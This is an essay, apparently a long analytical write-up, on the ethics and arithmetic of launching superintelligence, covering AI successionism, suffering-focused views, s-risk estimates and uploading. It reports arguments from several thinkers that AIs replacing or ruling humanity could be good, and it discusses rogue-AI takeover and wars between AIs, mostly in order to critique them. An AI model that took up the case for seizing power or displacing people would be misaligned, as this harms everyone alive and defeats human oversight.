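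According to the summary, reducing risk would still be overwhelmingly valuable if the world improved quickly and people could eliminate most later dangers. A successful superintelligence might make this possible by preventing wars and stopping engineered plagues. The astronomical case for caution and the selfish case for speed therefore both depend on the hope that a good launch would make the world very safe. Someone who doubts this has less reason to sacrifice for the distant future or to gamble their life on AI.

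### Dying for strangers

For someone who is old or seriously ill, a 29-year wait would very probably mean death. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought it monstrous to ask this of them. The reader argued that if more than 10²³ possible people each count for something, everyone alive today becomes negligible. The reader called this "a ghastly moral stance" and said they would reject it even if they thought AI was more dangerous.

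Counting future lives can lead to disturbing conclusions. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Taken literally, this could justify letting 100 million people die to make extinction very slightly less likely. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians treating this claim as a guide to policy. He still cares about future generations and opposes a rush to superintelligence, so a person can hold both of those views without deciding every question by which option would save the most lives.

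Another reader replied that delaying a cure does not harm anyone, because it only withholds a benefit. Cancer patients can sue a factory whose fumes made them ill, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered a cure. The critic answered that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. The comparison is fair in that a ban would stop people who want to continue. But if the operation might kill everyone in the city as well as the patient, the other residents would have good reason to stop the surgeon.

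People can also give future generations partial weight. One commenter reprogrammed Bostrom's model so that people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every wait in Bostrom's first table grew by at least four years. When people gave up half their life expectancy, every wait was at least 28 years.

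A tenth of a person's life expectancy is a bigger sacrifice than it may sound. An 11-year wait lowers the chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 71%, and people already close to death lose the most. But the risk that the launch kills everyone also falls, from 18.6% to 6.3%.

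## Impartial views that accept human replacement or put suffering first

Bostrom's largest estimate of future lives includes minds that run on computers. If such a mind matters as much as a person, a future without people might still be good. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that replacing humans with machines might be bad for us but good objectively. Some people now argue that humanity should welcome its replacement. Other impartial thinkers care most about preventing suffering, and would reject a galaxy of happy minds if it also contained too many in agony.

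### The case for machine successors

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a 2024 article about AI and extinction, credits earlier versions of the idea to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is the bluntest academic version. Shiller argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He also argues that we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever bodies and minds we choose, including minds that enjoy life more than ours do. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives.

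Shiller's premise applies only when the loss to living people is small, so it gives no support to a machine takeover that killed everyone. It fits better with a slow handover in which people live out their lives and have no children, although many people would not consider that a small loss either.

In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have blissful experiences we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI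 attended. One researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs trained on human writing would preserve the human spirit.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AIs as descendants because they inherit our culture, which has driven most human change for hundreds of thousands of years. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, also compares AIs to children, and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns off a misbehaving child. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when a journalist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

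Parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to kill them. Hanson's own account allows this objection, since he thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that least harm our other descendants. An AI that killed everyone's children would be far from meeting that standard.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett asks what would be lost if AIs with their own goals took over. He considers three moral perspectives and finds that a long delay to make AI safer is clearly beneficial from only one, which he does not find compelling. Total utilitarianism, one of the other two, does not clearly favor such a delay. Bostrom's argument for safety in *Astronomical Waste* depends on a catastrophe leaving the universe empty. If conscious machines built a civilization instead, much of the value Bostrom feared losing might still come about.

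A utilitarian could still prefer to keep humans in charge. In a very rich civilization, most of the value would probably come from someone deliberately creating good lives, because happiness produced as a by-product of industry may be small in comparison. The value of a civilization run by machines would then depend on whether they wanted to create happy minds, and even conscious machines might not.

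### Everyone alive loses and the total rises

An outcome can be better on an impartial view even though it is worse for every living person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8 billion people each have 40 good years left, and 100 billion more people will live after them for 70 good years each. If machines replace humanity, each living person gets 30 years at a quality weight of 0.8, which is worth 24 good years, and no more humans are born. The same resources then support a trillion machine minds, each with a life worth 20 good years.

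| Billions of good years | Humans continue | Machines replace them |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 320 | 192 |
| Later humans | 7,000 | 0 |
| Machine minds | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 7,320 | 20,192 |

Every living person loses 16 good years and the average life falls from about 68 good years to 20, yet the total almost triples. Derek Parfit called an extreme case of this pattern the "Repugnant Conclusion", in which a large enough population with lives barely worth living counts as better than a smaller one with excellent lives. *Eigenism* (2026) warns that the same reasoning leads utilitarians into a "temptation of replacement", because digital minds may be cheaper to run and easier to keep happy than people.

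Someone who accepts impartial value but objects to the result could give extra weight to people who already exist. The living lose 128 billion good years and later minds gain 13,000 billion, so to offset that gain, a year lost by a living person would have to count about 100 times as much as a year gained by someone who may never exist.

### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

Machines might talk and act as if they were blissful while feeling nothing at all. If so, the last human death would put out Faggella's flame, and the row for machine minds in the table would be zero. If machine minds have a probability p of being conscious, replacement raises the expected total only when

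192 + p × 20,000 > 7,320

which requires p to be above about 36%. Doubt about consciousness also makes the claims of the living count for more. At a probability of 40%, the expected gain to later minds is only 1,000 billion good years, and giving the living eight times the usual weight is enough to reject replacement.

These sums understate the problem because the mistake would be permanent. If the machines felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice. A utilitarian who takes *Astronomical Waste* seriously should therefore not rush to replace humans. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a thousand years spent finding out whether machines are conscious would be a tiny loss compared with billions of years of a universe without experience.

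*A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* raises another doubt about whether successors would do better. It appeals to the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. Humanity is the product of a long history of improvement, from the primordial soup to modern civilization, while an AI able to destroy us might have improved itself only briefly. By this rule, the AI would be more likely to stagnate or perish. The rule is crude, and an AI that had defeated humanity would have shown considerable ability, but winning a war is poor evidence that it could build a flourishing society afterwards.

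### Special ties and the claims of the living

Sigal Samuel, who reported on the symposium for Vox, rejects the cosmic standpoint. Samuel argues that value is always value *to someone*, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This explains why a parent can justifiably care more about their own child than about a cleverer child next door. The argument is weaker against the claim that machines matter morally, because a conscious machine would also be someone, and its life would have value to it.

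*Eigenism* tries to block replacement by giving the most moral weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each member of a group with the average difference they make when they join. The billionth identical AI agent would make almost no difference, so creating vast numbers of copies would add little. But if machines did everything better than a particular person, that person's contribution might be small, and the method could give them little weight when they most needed protection.

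People who are already alive have claims that don't depend on their being useful. Suppose a city council could let the residents of an old district freeze to death and then house ten times as many contented newcomers on the site. Total well-being might rise, but almost everyone would call it murder. This objection to replacement is strong whenever replacement kills people or takes what they need to live. It is much weaker if everyone freely decides to have no children, and opponents of that kind of replacement have to appeal to what humanity would lose by ending.

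In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit explains the view's appeal psychologically. People want to believe that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good, which is hard to reconcile with the thought that AI may kill everyone. Deciding that our replacement would be good removes the conflict. Anyone who finds the view comforting therefore has good reason to re-examine it, though this explanation doesn't affect the argument about happier machines.

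### Replacing people, changing them or governing them

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, complains that critics of "AI successionism" often conflate two views. True successionists want AIs to take over even if people die or lose out, which Alexander calls very bad. "Handoverists" think that AIs aligned with human interests could serve people better in power than human politicians do. For example, soldiers can now refuse to support a coup, but once machines replace them, that protection may depend on the machines' own commitment to democracy.

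Handing decisions to AIs could still lead to human replacement. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants most high-stakes decisions to go to well-tested, aligned AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments. An AI that found Shiller's moral argument convincing might decide that the people it governed should be replaced by happier beings. Anyone who wants reflective AIs in charge therefore needs to decide which moral conclusions those AIs may act on.

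In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) points to a different ambiguity, arguing that the label hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who want *posthumans* to take over, meaning people transformed by enhancement or mind uploading. The difference matters a great deal to a self-interested person, because someone who becomes a posthuman might live on. Torres doubts that ordinary humans would survive for long beside posthumans, since the humans would use up resources and serve no purpose. That prediction assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them, but most people don't treat their grandparents that way.

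In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one, and here it stands for humanity. Many readers took the post as support for replacing humanity, as Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), but Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans.

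### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres uses "existential ethics" to mean the study of whether human extinction would be good or bad, right or wrong. The main distinction is between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct, like that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that a process full of pain and early death would be terrible, but people disagree about the state that follows. The table shows how Torres's three groups of views apply to two ways in which humanity could end.

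| View | Everyone freely stops having children | Machines kill everyone and then flourish |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views: extinction is only as bad as the process | Not bad | Terrible, because of the suffering and deaths |
| Further-loss views: the absence of later generations is also bad | Very bad | Terrible for the victims, but the machines might make up for some of the later loss |
| Pro-extinctionist views: being extinct is better than continuing | Better than continuing | A terrible process, followed by a state whose value depends on the machines' lives |

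Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view but still wants to prevent an AI catastrophe because it would harm more than 8 billion people.

People who agree that we must avoid "human extinction" may mean different things by it. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and some other philosophers include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Under these definitions, machines could kill every *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. A person who hopes to survive therefore has reason to check which definition a safety plan uses.

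### When suffering counts for more than happiness

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Some supporters think that only a large amount of happiness can make up for suffering. Others think that no amount of happiness for one being can make up for the torture of another. Many readers have the same reaction to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery.

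A common argument for putting suffering first is that nobody misses out if a happy mind never exists, whereas a tormented mind has an urgent reason to want its torment to stop. The usual objection is that people willingly accept pain for the sake of good things in their own lives. Someone who gave happiness no weight would also have to prefer an empty universe to one with trillions of wonderful lives and a single headache. Milder versions of the view avoid this by setting a number, k, of units of happiness that outweigh one unit of suffering.

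Suppose that without superintelligence the future contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and that with it there would be 10,000 units of happiness and 500 of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally sees a choice between 90 and 9,500, and wants the launch. In general, the launch is better if

10,000 − 500k > 100 − 10k

which holds when k is below about 20. Someone with an exchange rate of 30 should oppose it, even though suffering would make up a smaller share of all experience than before. There would be 50 times as much of it.

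Some optimists have estimated that the future will contain a million times as much happiness as suffering, which would make the launch attractive under almost any weighting of suffering against happiness. But even a 1% chance that an equally large future would be half happiness and half suffering lowers the expected ratio to about 200 to one.

Delay is also bad by the standards of suffering-focused thinkers, because disease and factory farming continue during it. If a successful launch would end animal farming at once, a ten-year delay would mean 680 billion more animals killed for food, at 68 billion a year. But in the outcome from Sotala and Gloor's estimate, one in a billion minds around a single star lives in torment, which amounts to 10¹⁶ victims. If each animal and each of those minds counted equally, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of that outcome by more than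 0.007 percentage points. This calculation applies the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* to suffering, and it is just as sensitive to guesses about enormous numbers.

### Why they do not simply welcome extinction

With an exchange rate of 30, the future without superintelligence scores −200, the one with it scores −5,000, and an empty universe scores zero. A suffering-focused person who believed these figures would have to rank extinction above both futures, and critics are right to find that disturbing.

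Someone can rank an empty world higher without wanting to bring it about. David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts human extinction only if it happens because people choose not to have children, and most other pro-extinctionists also reject killing. Human extinction also might not reduce suffering. Wild animals would go on starving and being eaten, and if a superintelligence had caused the extinction, it could spread through space and create new minds that suffer, with no humans left to help them or the animals.

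Suffering-focused researchers also have reasons to cooperate with people who want humanity to last. Nearly everyone would like a future without torture, so a campaign to prevent the worst outcomes can attract wide support, whereas almost everyone would oppose a campaign against human survival. And people who are unsure of their moral theory shouldn't base every decision on it alone. For these reasons, the researchers mostly try to improve the future humanity will have if it survives. They think steering AI away from its worst failures may be easier than getting every detail of utopia right.

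### A rogue AI or one under human control

A rogue AI might look like the better outcome to someone who cares only about suffering, because killing all life on Earth would end the suffering here. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, leaves the question open in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He expects a rogue AI to colonize the galaxy in pursuit of its goals, and sees no guarantee that it would care about the suffering of less powerful creatures.

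An AI indifferent to suffering could cause it on a huge scale. It might need worker robots or simulated creatures that could feel pain, and it would accept their suffering for the slightest benefit. Evolution is a discouraging precedent because it has no aims and still filled the world with animals that suffer. But a rogue AI would also lack several human motives for causing pain, such as a taste for meat and a desire to punish enemies. An AI under human control could act on those motives, or on a slightly mistaken idea of what people want, though it could also act on human compassion.

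The answer therefore depends on which kinds of minds can suffer, which nobody knows. If simple worker robots can suffer, a rogue AI could be far worse than a human tyranny confined to a few planets. If only minds much like ours can suffer, a rogue AI might create very few of them, and human control could be the greater danger. Tomasik also expects a single authority to control the world in the long run, because computers can reprogram their servants to want to obey, which kings could not do. Whichever kind of AI took control, its mistakes could last indefinitely.

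Tom Davidson, quoted in Wisdom of Crowds' *Humanity Matters*, argues that rule by AI might be better than rule by a small group of humans. He says evolution made humans selfish, while current AIs tend to be kind and cooperative. But comparing a well-behaved chatbot with a dictator would be unfair to humanity, because an AI that seized power against people's wishes would be less cooperative than it had seemed.

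None of this gives a suffering-focused person a reason to help a rogue AI or to stop caring about safety. Tomasik thinks altruists can do a great deal of good in AI ethics and policy, in ways that other people would also welcome. He expects AI to transform society gradually, which would give many more people a chance to influence the result than if one project suddenly pulled ahead.

### The world's suffering and one person's

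The readers who responded to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by raising fates worse than death were mostly thinking of human victims. A suffering-focused critic would also object that Bostrom sets aside digital minds, which could make up nearly all the victims.

If trillions of artificial workers suffered around distant stars, a purely selfish person would have nothing to fear, though someone focused on suffering might think that future worse than extinction. But almost anyone who added up welfare impartially would count a future as a success if everyone flourished except a few hundred dissidents whom a government punished for centuries.

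The two worries can also lead to different spending. Suppose one safeguard removes a 1% chance that all 8 billion living people end up in torment, and another removes a 1% chance that 10¹⁶ artificial minds do. A self-interested person would choose the first, but someone who counted everyone's suffering equally would choose the second because it protects more than a million times as many victims.

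## How likely and how bad the worst outcomes would have to be

Someone who thinks only of their own future still has to consider the chance of ending up in misery. Bostrom's launch-or-never rule covers only an ordinary life, a very long life and sudden death. It leaves out a life worse than death, so it can't be used to work out how likely or how bad such a life would have to be before the gamble stopped being worth taking.

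### What counts as "arcane"

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a consideration "mundane" if most educated modern people would understand it and not find it outlandish, once they accept the technology as given. He calls all other considerations "arcane", including those involving theology, aliens, infinite ethics, trade between superintelligences, and digital minds with moral status. He thinks arcane considerations matter, but leaves them out because they are harder to understand and would obscure simpler points.

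One reader defended *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for leaving out suffering risks, taking them to be arcane and therefore deliberately excluded. The same reader wasn't sure they had to be excluded, because people already worry in public that their political enemies might win for ever, and AI companies and governments reason this way about the United States and China. A blunter reply was that fates worse than death already occur, and that better medicine could make them worse. Another critic suspected that treating early death as the worst possibility comes easily to people who are safe and comfortable.

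Only some routes to such a fate are arcane by Bostrom's own definition. Extortion between superintelligences and the mistreatment of copied minds are on his list, or close to it, but a dictator who keeps prisoners alive to keep punishing them is not. People can understand that danger from ordinary news, and its only new element is medicine that Bostrom already assumes.

He gives a respectable reason for the restriction in a footnote. Without it, a person's expected remaining lifespan might be infinite both with and without AGI, and the two could not be compared. But 1,400 years in a cell is finite, so his calculation could easily include it.

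### Adding a fourth outcome

The calculations that follow are new and use Bostrom's figures of 40 years for an ordinary life and 1,400 for a successful launch. Let x be the chance that a launch kills everyone at once, and s the chance that it leaves a particular person in a fate worse than death. Each year of that fate has a quality weight of −k, so one bad year cancels k good ones. Assume that the bad life lasts as long as the good one, that good years have a weight of 1, and that the person counts all years equally. Launching is better than an ordinary life if

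(1 − x − s) × 1,400 − s × k × 1,400 > 40

which rearranges to

s < (1 − x − 40/1,400) / (1 + k)

If s is zero, this is the same as Bostrom's rule. If the risk of death is 20%, the limit on s is about 39% for k = 1, 7% for k = 10 and 0.8% for k = 100, where one bad day cancels out 100 good ones.

Nobody has measured a k of 10 or 100, since the health economists' interviews stop at 1. Higher values are guesses.

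In this formula, one extra percentage point of s does as much harm as 1 + k extra points of x. For someone with a k of 100, cutting the chance of a fate worse than death by a tenth of a point would be worth slightly more than cutting the chance of sudden death by ten points. Such a person has a selfish reason to want researchers to study fates worse than death as well as extinction.

A bad life might also be much shorter than a good one. If it lasts L years and ends in death, the limit becomes

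s < (1,400 × (1 − x) − 40) / (1,400 + k × L)

The table gives the highest s at which launching still beats an ordinary life, again with a 20% risk of sudden death.

| Good years that one bad year cancels (k) | Suffering lasts 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% | 72% | 39% |
| 10 | 77% | 72% | 45% | 7% |
| 100 | 72% | 45% | 9.5% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.08% |

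For k = 100, cutting the suffering from 1,400 years to ten raises the limit from 0.8% to 45%. The argument that the singularity is a bad gamble because it could lead to a fate worse than death therefore depends on how long that fate would last, as well as how horrible it would be.

Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year has less to gain, because an ordinary life is worth about 18 years to them and the long good life about 33. With a 20% risk of death, the limit on s falls to 12% for k = 1, 2.2% for k = 10 and 0.24% for k = 100. A shorter ordeal also helps this person much less than it helps a patient one, because ten years of suffering straight after the launch still count for almost nine years after discounting. The limit for k = 100 then rises only to 0.9%.

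Risk aversion also lowers the limits. In Bostrom's risk-averse model, without discounting, 1,400 good years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. If each additional good year is worth less than the one before, but each additional bad year is just as bad, the undiscounted limit for k = 100 falls from 0.8% to 0.3%. But it is unclear whether the thousandth year of agony would be as bad as the first.

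### When the gamble is worse than death

A launch can be a worse choice than an ordinary life without being worse than death. If the good and bad lives last equally long, it is worse than immediate death only when

s × k > 1 − x − s

The right-hand side is the chance of the good outcome. With a 20% risk of sudden death, s has to exceed 40% for k = 1, 7.3% for k = 10 and 0.79% for k = 100.

These figures are only slightly higher than the limits for beating an ordinary life, because 40 years is short compared with 1,400. A patient person will therefore find few gambles that are worse than an ordinary life but better than death. An impatient person will find many more, since at k = 100 and a 3% discount rate, any s between 0.24% and 0.79% makes the launch a mistake but not worse than dying.

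An optimist therefore has to believe that a good future is more than k times as likely as a terrible one. This only means more likely when k is 1, but it means more than 100 times as likely when k is 100.

### The estimates people have made

Very few people have estimated how likely or how bad the worst outcomes would be. The forum question *How likely are "s-risks" (large-scale suffering outcomes) from unaligned AI* mentions an introduction by Kaj Sotala and the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk, and asks for rough published probabilities, or at least for models and arguments. Surveys of researchers usually ask about extinction, or about extinction and permanent loss of control together, so an answer of 25% is compatible with almost any value of s.

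The most definite estimate comes from a forum post, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, which puts the chance of an s-risk at 0.1% to 10% between now and shortly after the first superintelligence. The post gives a chance of perhaps 90% that several powerful AIs will emerge together, partly because progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was quite slow. It then offers a guess that s-risks are 1% to 10% as likely as that, since one failure of coordination could start a war between AIs, and a single uncooperative AI with 1% of the others' power might be enough to cause it. Multiplying the two gives 0.9% to 9%, a little narrower than the published range.

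The 90% estimate has some support, since Bostrom also thinks the leading developer is only months ahead, but the 1% to 10% estimate has almost none. A commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* asked why the AIs would not avoid such a war themselves. If game theory offers a way for all intelligent agents to avoid conflict, the AIs should find and use it, because they would all gain from trade.

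The post's author gives escrow as an example of such a solution. Two people who don't trust each other may fight over goods they could have traded, until someone thinks of having a neutral party hold them. An AI that could fight a war could presumably also invent escrow, but it would have to do so before the first serious dispute, and a side that expected to win might not want it. The commenter's objection is a good reason to prefer the lower end of the range, but it doesn't eliminate the risk.

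Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was more sceptical in 2011. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes an interview in which he was asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction or suffering. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", doubted that anybody had a good estimate, and thought prolonged suffering "quite unlikely". But he went on to discuss a machine that had decided to get rid of us. Suffering serves the least purpose in that case, so we can infer little from it about a machine that obeys a cruel owner.

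Others discuss the odds without giving numbers for the worst case. Nikola Jurkovic, in *Mourning a life without AI*, thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, but sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years. One commenter objected that this left out billions of years of dystopia, for example under an AI that cared too much about engagement from living humans. Another replied that it is difficult to make an AI care about humans at all, and that anyone who managed it could probably make it care in a good way. A third commenter would be scared to live under a dictatorship run by a current language model, despite thinking that these models already care about people in some sense.

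The reply makes it plausible that good outcomes are several times as likely as terrible ones, but it is hard to see how it could support a ratio of 100 to 1. It addresses only whether engineers could make an AI care about people, and a ruler who can do that can also tell the AI which people to care about.

### From everyone's risk to one person's

Even a reliable estimate of the chance of an s-risk would not give us s, because the victims might all be artificial minds. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 5%, and people now alive are among the victims in one case out of ten. If everyone now alive suffers in those cases, s is 0.5%.

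The range from 0.1% to 10% settles little when people apply it to themselves. With a 20% risk of sudden death, a person should want the launch if their k is below about 770 at the bottom of the range, but only if it is below about 7 at the top.

People also mean different fates by "worse than death", and the milder ones are probably more likely. The servitude that cousin_it fears might be common, but many forms of it would have a k close to zero, so it is better to count servitude and torment separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance of servitude with a k of 0.2 and a 0.5% chance of torment with a k of 100, both for 1,400 years. Multiplying each chance by 1 + k gives 0.12 for the servitude and 0.505 for the torment. The total, 0.625, is below the limit of 0.771 (1 − 0.2 − 40/1,400), so the launch is worth it. If the chance of torment doubles to 1%, the total is 1.13 and the person should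 refuse. Torment accounts for most of the total in both cases, although it is the less likely fate and the one people know least about.

Better estimates may be slow to arrive. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* includes a guess that perhaps a tenth as many people work on s-risks as on alignment. One commenter there finds it frightening to think about the subject for long because of past trauma related to pain, and would not be surprised if some alignment researchers avoid it for similar reasons.

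### Whether a tiny chance should decide the matter

Jurkovic imagines a button that has a 60% chance of killing whoever presses it and a 15% chance of sending them to a utopia for billions of years. Jurkovic would be very scared to press it, even though pressing it has a far higher expected value than a normal life.

A commenter on *Mourning a life without AI* misread the odds as 60% utopia and 15% death, and might have pressed the button if family and friends could come too. But the commenter would refuse if there were any chance of a thousand years of physical torture, even with a 99.99% chance of utopia.

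Refusing at those odds doesn't require very strange assumptions. A 0.01% chance of 1,000 years of torture is an expected tenth of a year of torture. If the utopia lasts 1,400 years, a person who would otherwise have 40 ordinary years should refuse if their k is above about 13,600. If it lasts a billion years, k has to be above about ten billion.

Refusing the button over "any chance at all" of torture requires an infinite k. Someone with an infinite k would always have to choose whatever made torture least likely, even if that meant giving up every friend and everything they own to reduce the chance from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. Refusing the button also wouldn't make them safe, since somebody else might build a similar machine. Hardly anyone avoids risk this strictly. People drive to work knowing that a crash could leave them with terrible burns.

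The commenter thought any formula would either produce fanaticism, where remote possibilities force conclusions that nobody can accept, or need an arbitrary breakpoint beyond which torture becomes infinitely bad. If a thousand years of torture is past the breakpoint, it is hard to explain why 999 years would not be.

Philosophers discuss a similar problem under the name "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for $100 and promises to pay back an infinite amount tomorrow. If there is any chance the stranger is honest, the expected gain is infinite, yet handing over the money seems foolish. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* considers the obvious solution of treating extremely small probabilities as zero. But any cutoff, whether one in a million, a billion or a trillion, looks somewhat arbitrary.

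The center, which works to prevent s-risks, argues that they are too probable to ignore, wherever one sets the threshold. They could come about in many independent ways, through mechanisms that have already caused mass suffering, such as tyranny and factory farming. New technology keeps adding more ways, and a much larger future population would mean more potential victims. The center adds that nobody can calculate the precise probability.

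The point about independent routes is sound. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance each add up to almost 1%, and someone who ignored each one for being small would overlook the total. But each route may need several things to go wrong. If a route has four steps, each with a one in ten chance given the ones before it, its probability is only 0.01%. The argument from population doesn't apply to self-interest, because a larger future population adds victims without making a person alive today more likely to be one of them.

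But most people don't face the puzzle about tiny probabilities, because Pascal's mugging becomes a serious problem only when k runs into the millions. A k of 100 puts the limit at 0.8%, and people don't treat a chance like that as zero in other parts of life. Many healthy people in their early twenties buy life insurance, even though their chance of dying in the coming year is only about 0.07%.

### Whether bliss could make up for it

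*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* may come from one of those people. Its author would accept one second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of 1 to 300 million. If the good and bad lives last equally long and the risk of sudden death is 20%, this ratio limits s to roughly one in 400 million.

That ratio is hard to believe. If a good year counts for no more than a year of extreme bliss, about four seconds of extreme suffering would cancel 40 good years. Many people have endured far longer agony from burns or kidney stones and are glad to be alive. The author admits that the ratio is "highly unstable" and changes with the scenario, so it is better evidence of how strongly some people feel than of how bad suffering is.

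A future with better pleasures would raise the limit. If each good year has a weight of b, where b is 1 for an ordinary good year, the condition becomes

s < (b × (1 − x) − 40/1,400) / (b + k)

With a k of 100 and a 20% risk of death, the limit rises from 0.8% to 7% if life after the launch is ten times as good as now, and to 40% if it is 100 times as good. The limit depends mostly on the ratio of k to b. Making both lives longer by the same factor hardly changes it. If each lasts a billion years, the limit for k = 100 and b = 1 is still about 0.8%.

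Nobody knows whether pleasure can be as intense as the worst pain. Pain may seem stronger because injury can kill an animal in seconds, so evolution made escaping it more urgent than seeking pleasure. If that is the explanation, a redesigned brain might feel pleasure as intense as the worst pain. But redesign could also make pain more intense, so someone who assumes a large b has no obvious reason to keep k unchanged.

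The familiar objection to letting one being's happiness make up for another's torture has less force here, because the same person accepts both the chance of bliss and the chance of torment. Still, someone being tormented would get no comfort from having once had a good chance of bliss. A person who wants to be able to defend the choice to their later self, however things turn out, has a reason to be more cautious than the formula implies.

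One commenter on *Mourning a life without AI* recommends that kind of caution. If an AI design could turn out nice, nasty or indifferent to humans, the commenter would accept equal cuts in the chances of nice and nasty to make indifference more likely. Suppose indifference means sudden death, and good years have a weight of 1. The trade is then worth making when k is above 1 if the good and bad lives last equally long, but k has to be above 140 if the nasty outcome lasts only ten years. The trade is slightly better if an indifferent AI would leave people alone to live ordinary lives than if it would kill them.

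### Why this is no reason to end one's life

Some people who read about these risks become very frightened and wonder whether they would be safer dead. Writers who have taken the question seriously say that these readers should not act on such speculation. Nobody knows s or k well enough for calculations like those above to guide that decision, and guesses about the future cannot outweigh the certain loss of the person's life and the harm to the people around them.

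Fear also makes the worst case feel much more likely than it is, because the body reacts to a distant possibility as if it were an immediate danger. Rest, company and time away from the subject help. The same writers think good futures are far more likely than prolonged torment, and note that there is still time to help bring one about. Anyone who is thinking about suicide, for this or any other reason, should tell someone they trust and contact a doctor or a crisis line now. These people can help even if they know nothing about superintelligence.

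### Evidence that would change the numbers

Experiments could reduce some of the uncertainty about s before anyone builds a superintelligence. Researchers can study how AI systems go wrong when training almost succeeds. If the systems tend to ignore people, the main danger is death or neglect, but if they tend to pursue a distorted idea of what is good for people, s should go up. Researchers could also test whether AIs from rival developers keep agreements with each other and refuse to make threats, which would supply evidence that the guess of 1% to 10% now lacks.

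The political evidence may matter more. A person should raise their estimate of s if a few people gain control of the most capable systems and nobody can stop them, and lower it if those systems reliably refuse to help anyone, including their owners, imprison or torture people. Members of groups that a likely ruler already persecutes should start with a higher estimate.

The best people to ask about k are those who have survived torture, severe burns or extreme chronic pain and later recovered. Interviewers could ask how many good years they would give up to avoid going through the same period again, using a method that allows values below −1. The answers would be imperfect, because memories of pain fade and those who died cannot be asked, but they would come from people who have experienced both conditions they are comparing, unlike most of the patients in the Philadelphia survey.

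The most valuable discovery would be a reliable way to free people from captors. Suppose nobody could hold a person for more than a year, and the person then lived the rest of their 1,400 years free and healthy. Even if k were 1,000, the terrible year would cancel 1,000 good ones and leave about 400. With a 20% risk of sudden death, launching would then be better than an ordinary life for a patient person, however high s was.

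## Whether a given person would survive the change, and who would gain from it

The calculations so far assume that the person who takes the gamble is the one who enjoys the long life afterwards. That assumption could fail if the being who lives on is not really the same person, or if the long lives go mainly to other people.

### Would an upload be conscious, and would it be me?

If doctors rejuvenate a person, that person keeps their own brain, so hardly anyone would doubt that they had survived. Survival is more doubtful with uploading, which moves a mind from a brain to a computer. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three methods. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner reads the brain and leaves it intact. In gradual uploading,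 tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to imitate them, and replace them until nothing biological is left.

From a self-interested point of view, the value of a singularity depends on whether the person survives it. Chalmers divides this into whether an upload of that person would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

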